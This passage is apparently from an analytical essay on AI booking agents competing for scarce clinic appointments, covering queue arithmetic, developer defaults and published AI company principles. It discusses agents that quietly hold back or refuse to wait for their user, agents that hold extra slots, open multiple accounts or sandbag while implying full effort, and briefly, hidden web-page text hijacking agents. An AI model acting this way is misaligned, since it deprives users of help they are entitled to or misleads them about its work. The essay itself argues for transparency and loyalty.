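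Speculative holds harm others even when each agent books only one place in the end. Suppose the clinic's site reserves a slot for 15 minutes while a patient fills in the form. An agent could reserve three slots and then ask its user which one she prefers. If 34 agents did this at once, they would block all 100 appointments but book only 34. Anyone who looked at the page during those 15 minutes would see a full calendar, and some people would give up. An agent can avoid this by asking its user which times suit her before the release.

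Releasing a place promptly is the easiest kind of restraint to ask for, because the user gives up something she no longer wants. An agent with access to her calendar may do this better than she would, since it can notice that the appointment clashes with a trip she has just booked. The agent should return the place to the clinic, because passing it to a chosen person would repeat the scalper's trick of cancelling and rebooking.

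A user whose agent honestly identifies itself can lose her place if the site turns away every agent that declares itself and fails to detect the others. Identification also helps other claimants only if the allocator uses the information, for instance to run a separate draw for agents.

The user may not be able to give her agent a reliable answer about what the allocator intended. If the clinic's page allows "one request per patient", she may know no better than the agent whether a request for a cancelled slot counts towards that limit, and she benefits if it doesn't. The agent should first look for the clinic's own explanation, or write to the clinic if there is time. It can then ask her what only she can decide, such as whether to go ahead before the clinic replies.

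None of the conduct in the table slows an agent down at a timed release. An agent that identifies itself and makes only one claim can still submit it 50 milliseconds after 9:00. To limit speed, a developer would need a further rule, such as barring an agent from submitting a form sooner than a person could type it.

### When holding back helps people without agents

In the clinic's online line with 60 agent users, people without agents wait about 4.4 hours for the 40 remaining places. If ten of the 60 stop using their agents and wait in line themselves, 350 people compete for 50 places, and the wait falls by less than eight minutes, to about 4.3 hours. The 340 people who never had agents get about nine more places and gain about 110 dollars in total. The ten who gave up their agents lose about 490 dollars in total, because an agent was worth an average of 50 dollars to each of them and a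 chance in the line is worth about one dollar.

The ten lose so much more than the others gain because people spend hours competing for each place the agents leave. People in line gain only a slightly shorter wait.

It matters a great deal which users hold back. Suppose the ten agent users who want an appointment least, none of whom values one at more than 17 dollars, drop out altogether. They give up about 83 dollars in total, and the people in line gain about 132. When *n* people without agents compete for *k* places, one more place raises their combined net surplus by about

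100 · *k* / *n* dollars

This is about 12 dollars for the first place that an agent user gives up and nearly 15 for the tenth. Judged by net surplus, a user should therefore give up her place if she values it at less than about 14 dollars. Before joining the line, an agent could ask her whether she really needs the appointment that week. She could exaggerate, but some people who asked for an appointment only because it was easy would probably drop out.

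When agents outnumber places, holding back stops helping people without agents. Suppose 150 of the 400 people have agents. Their agents take all 100 places, so each user has about a 66.7 percent chance. If one user holds back, the chance for the other 149 rises to 67.1 percent, and people without agents still get nothing. If *A* people have agents and there are *P* places, with *A* at least as large as *P*, the number who must hold back before one place reaches anybody else is

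*A* − *P* + 1

If 150 agent users compete for 100 appointments, 51 of them must hold back before anyone without an agent gets one. The first 50 to hold back each give up a two-in-three chance of an appointment, and only other agent users benefit. A user who wants to help people without agents can't see how many others are holding back, so she has little reason to start.

### A default for many users at once

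A developer can change the behaviour of many agents with one decision. Suppose three large developers each supply agents to 45 of the 150 agent users, and the other 15 use small, unrestrained tools. The clinic releases its appointments at 9:00, and some of the large developers make their agents fill in the form at the speed of a person. The table shows each person's chance of getting an appointment. "Everyone else" includes people without agents and people whose agents have slowed down.

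| Large developers that slow their agents | Fast agents left | Chance with a fast agent | Chance for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 67% | 0% |
| One | 105 | 95% | 0% |
| Two | 60 | 100% | 12% |
| Three | 15 | 100% | 22% |

If only one developer restrains its agents, it harms its own customers and helps only its rivals' customers. People without agents gain nothing until a second developer joins. Developers therefore have good reason to wait for each other. To avoid this, each could promise a default that takes effect only once enough others have adopted it.

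This default wastes nobody's time. In every row, winners value their appointments at 50 dollars on average, so total net surplus stays at 5,000 dollars and only its distribution changes. If the three developers refused to let agents wait in the overnight line, their 135 users would have to queue in person for an appointment, and total net surplus would fall to about 1,690 dollars. The 250 people who never had agents would receive only about 610 dollars of that. Developers that want to help people without agents should therefore limit agents' speed and duplicate claims before they limit how long agents can wait.

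Users may leave a restrained agent for an unrestrained one. When two developers slow their agents, a user who switches to a fast agent raises her chance of getting an appointment from 12 percent to near certainty. If 40 of the 90 affected users switch, fast agents again take every appointment. With three developers, 85 of the 135 would have to switch, so a wider agreement is harder to undo, although each user still gains by switching. Many people keep their phone's default settings, but they are less likely to after losing an appointment they badly wanted.

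An allocator could reduce the temptation by giving restrained agents something in return, such as the separate draw described earlier. Developers could then have their agents register for that draw by default, which would give their users a fair chance of an appointment. With restraint alone, those users would have to compete with faster tools for whatever appointments remained.

### Whether agents would act on such a default

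Some of the early evidence on restraint comes from GovSim, a 2024 study in which AI models shared resources such as a fishery. Outcomes improved when the researchers prompted the models to consider what would happen if everyone did the same. The models are now old, and restraint works differently in a fishery than in a clinic. Fish that one agent leaves can breed, so everyone who fishes there, including that agent, may be better off later, whereas a clinic appointment that an agent leaves goes to somebody else.

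In the two 2026 experiments described earlier, agents crowded onto the same road or option even when told about the others, which suggests that general appeals to consider others can fail. But in both experiments, an agent did well only if it chose differently from the others, which is hard for copies of the same model. An agent can follow a specific limit, such as making one claim or checking a page five times a day, without guessing what other agents will do. A developer can also enforce such limits in the software around the model, so they don't depend on how the model reasons. The experiments are therefore a better argument for specific limits than against restraint in general.

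None of these three studies put agents in a queue. Researchers could test agents in one by asking them to get the earliest appointment on a mock booking site with too few places. They could vary whether the site displays a request for one claim per person, whether the request includes a reason, and how badly the user wants the appointment. For each agent, they could count the accounts it opened, the slots it held without booking, and how many times it told the user that it was holding back.

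### OpenAI's published rules

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both publish the principles they use in training. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) ranks instructions by who gives them. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by its other rules, then instructions from developers who build products on its models, and then instructions from users. Guidelines come last, and context alone can override them.

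OpenAI asks its models to respect the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording. But this applies to instructions from someone with authority, which text on a web page lacks by default. If the clinic asks visitors on its page not to use agents, the model doesn't have to treat that as an order unless, for example, its user has told it to follow the site's rules.

Agents shouldn't treat text on web pages as orders, because a malicious site could then take control of an agent with a line of hidden text. But a model that observes this restriction can follow the intent of its user's instructions very faithfully without following the intent of the clinic's rule.

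OpenAI's fixed rules protect outsiders from some harms. They mostly prohibit conduct that could contribute to a catastrophe, directly injure people or break the law. Presumably that includes breaking a legal ban, such as Britain's on booking a driving test for somebody else. It is much less clear that the rules prohibit lawfully claiming a clinic appointment, even if another patient misses out.

OpenAI writes in an explanation of its approach that agents often have to fill in missing details themselves "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". This advice is easy to apply to an agent that holds three slots when its user wants one. It is harder to apply to the booking itself, because another patient's loss of the slot is a side effect but also an unavoidable result of what the user asked for.

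### Anthropic's published rules

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* gives more explicit weight to people outside the conversation. It distinguishes principals, whose instructions Claude should follow, from people whose interests Claude should only take into account. It says Claude should be like "a contractor who builds what their clients want but won’t violate safety codes", and should take care with actions that are "legal but moderately harmful to third parties or society".

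Anthropic holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does without being asked than for what a user requests. If a patient asks her agent for the earliest appointment, it is worse by this standard for the agent to open a second account on its own initiative than to make the single claim she requested.

The factors that Anthropic lists for weighing a harm include how likely and severe it is, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects and how much difference Claude's action makes. If an agent considers that last factor one booking at a time, its claim will seem harmless in the cases where agents together do the most damage. When 150 agents compete for 100 places, a single agent that holds back doesn't help people without agents, because another agent will take the place.

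But Anthropic also points out that Claude's decisions are more like policies than individual choices, because many people send it similar requests. It suggests imagining the same message from 1,000 users and choosing the best response to all of them. Anthropic's examples concern information that a few users might misuse, but the reasoning also applies to a queue. If one model acts for 90 of the clinic's 150 agent users, the relevant comparison is between all 90 racing and none racing. If none race, 40 places are left for other people.

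This is the same reasoning as the GovSim prompt, and it is more convincing for a widely used model than for an individual. A single patient who asks what would happen if everyone held back can't make that happen, but a developer can change what all of its model's agents do. The policy still has to account for agents from other companies, or it may achieve no more than the first developer did in the table.

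Other parts of *Claude's Constitution* weigh against holding back. Anthropic warns that refusing to help is never automatically safe, and it doesn't want Claude to turn down reasonable requests because of unlikely harms or ask needless questions during simple tasks. It also wants Claude to strongly prefer conventional behaviour, and to raise a concern or decline before doing anything more drastic. An agent that quietly left the line for the sake of strangers would fit poorly with this guidance.

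Anthropic's rules for users are clearer about multiple accounts. *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* (March 2026), a help page, forbids people to use agents to create or manage multiple accounts "to evade detection or circumvent platform safeguards". A patient whose agent opened ten accounts to get around a limit of one would break this rule. The page also forbids spamming government services and overwhelming servers with traffic to disrupt them, but an agent that checks a booking page once a minute does neither. Anthropic presents these as examples rather than a complete list, and none covers an agent that makes one claim very early or very fast.

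Anthropic has since revised the policy behind that page. According to Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?*, the new version takes effect on 12 November 2026 and has a section on deceptive activity of any kind, including using fake accounts to spread content. The reported examples concern messages and posts, so it is unclear whether the section would apply to invented patients.

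Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. The documents are good evidence of what the companies intend, but only records of real bookings could show how their agents treat other claimants.

### Loyalty to a patient

A patient who sends an agent to book a medical appointment expects it to act for her. She may be in pain, and the agent has no information about the other 399 people. If it gives up her place out of concern for them, the place may go to someone who needs it less. Few people would expect her brother to do this if he were booking for her.

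Anthropic similarly holds that in a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side but shouldn't represent its interests. But someone else in the clinic's line is in a weaker position than a party to a negotiation, because she can't refuse the deal and may never learn that an agent took the place she would have had.

The earlier calculation supports an agent's loyalty to its user in many cases. With 60 agent users, a place that one of them gives up is worth about 12 dollars to the people in line as a group. If the patient values it at 80 dollars, she loses far more than the group gains when her agent holds back. People without agents can still object that the line treats them unfairly, whatever the total, but one patient's sacrifice would barely change that.

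A reasonable agent would distinguish between kinds of restraint by how much its user would lose. A patient loses almost nothing she had a good claim to if her agent makes only one claim, holds no extra slots and releases any place she can't use. But she can lose the appointment if the agent fills in the form at human speed, so a developer has a stronger case for slowing it down when enough other agents also slow down. The agent shouldn't decide on its own to refuse to wait for her, particularly if she can't wait in person.

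The clinic can also compare medical needs much better than an agent can. An agent hears from only one patient, and if agents held back for users with minor complaints, people would soon learn to describe their complaints as serious. A nurse who questions everyone can at least compare the answers. If a patient tells her agent that her symptoms are getting worse, the agent may help her most by directing her to the clinic's urgent service, which can put her ahead of the line for a reason the other patients would accept.

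### Telling the user

If an agent holds back, its user needs to know. A patient who assumes the software is doing all it can will stay at home on Monday, and may blame several weeks of failure on bad luck. If she had known, she could have queued in person, asked a relative to help or used a different tool.

Anthropic doesn't want Claude to "sandbag", which means giving deliberately worse help while implying that it is doing its best. Claude can keep its reasons to itself, but it should act as a "transparent conscientious objector" and make clear that it isn't helping fully. OpenAI promises ChatGPT users transparency about the important rules behind its models' behaviour, mainly by publishing the *Model Spec*. A patient is unlikely to read a long policy document before she books an appointment, so a sentence from the agent would be more useful.

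An agent that is going to decline should also do so early. Anthropic compares Claude to a surgeon who should decline an operation beforehand rather than stop halfway through. For the clinic's overnight line, the agent should tell its user before 21:00 on Sunday. If it tells her at 8:55 on Monday, the line will have formed and she can do very little.

If a developer discloses that its agent holds back by default, some users may switch to an agent that doesn't. Hiding the default to keep those users would mislead the people the agent is supposed to serve, and many of them would leave once a journalist or a competitor revealed it.

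A useful notice would be short and specific. For example, if two of the three large developers had slowed their agents, the patient's agent could tell her on Sunday that it will make one request at the speed of a person typing, that she has about a one in eight chance of getting an appointment, and that she should phone the clinic if her need is urgent.
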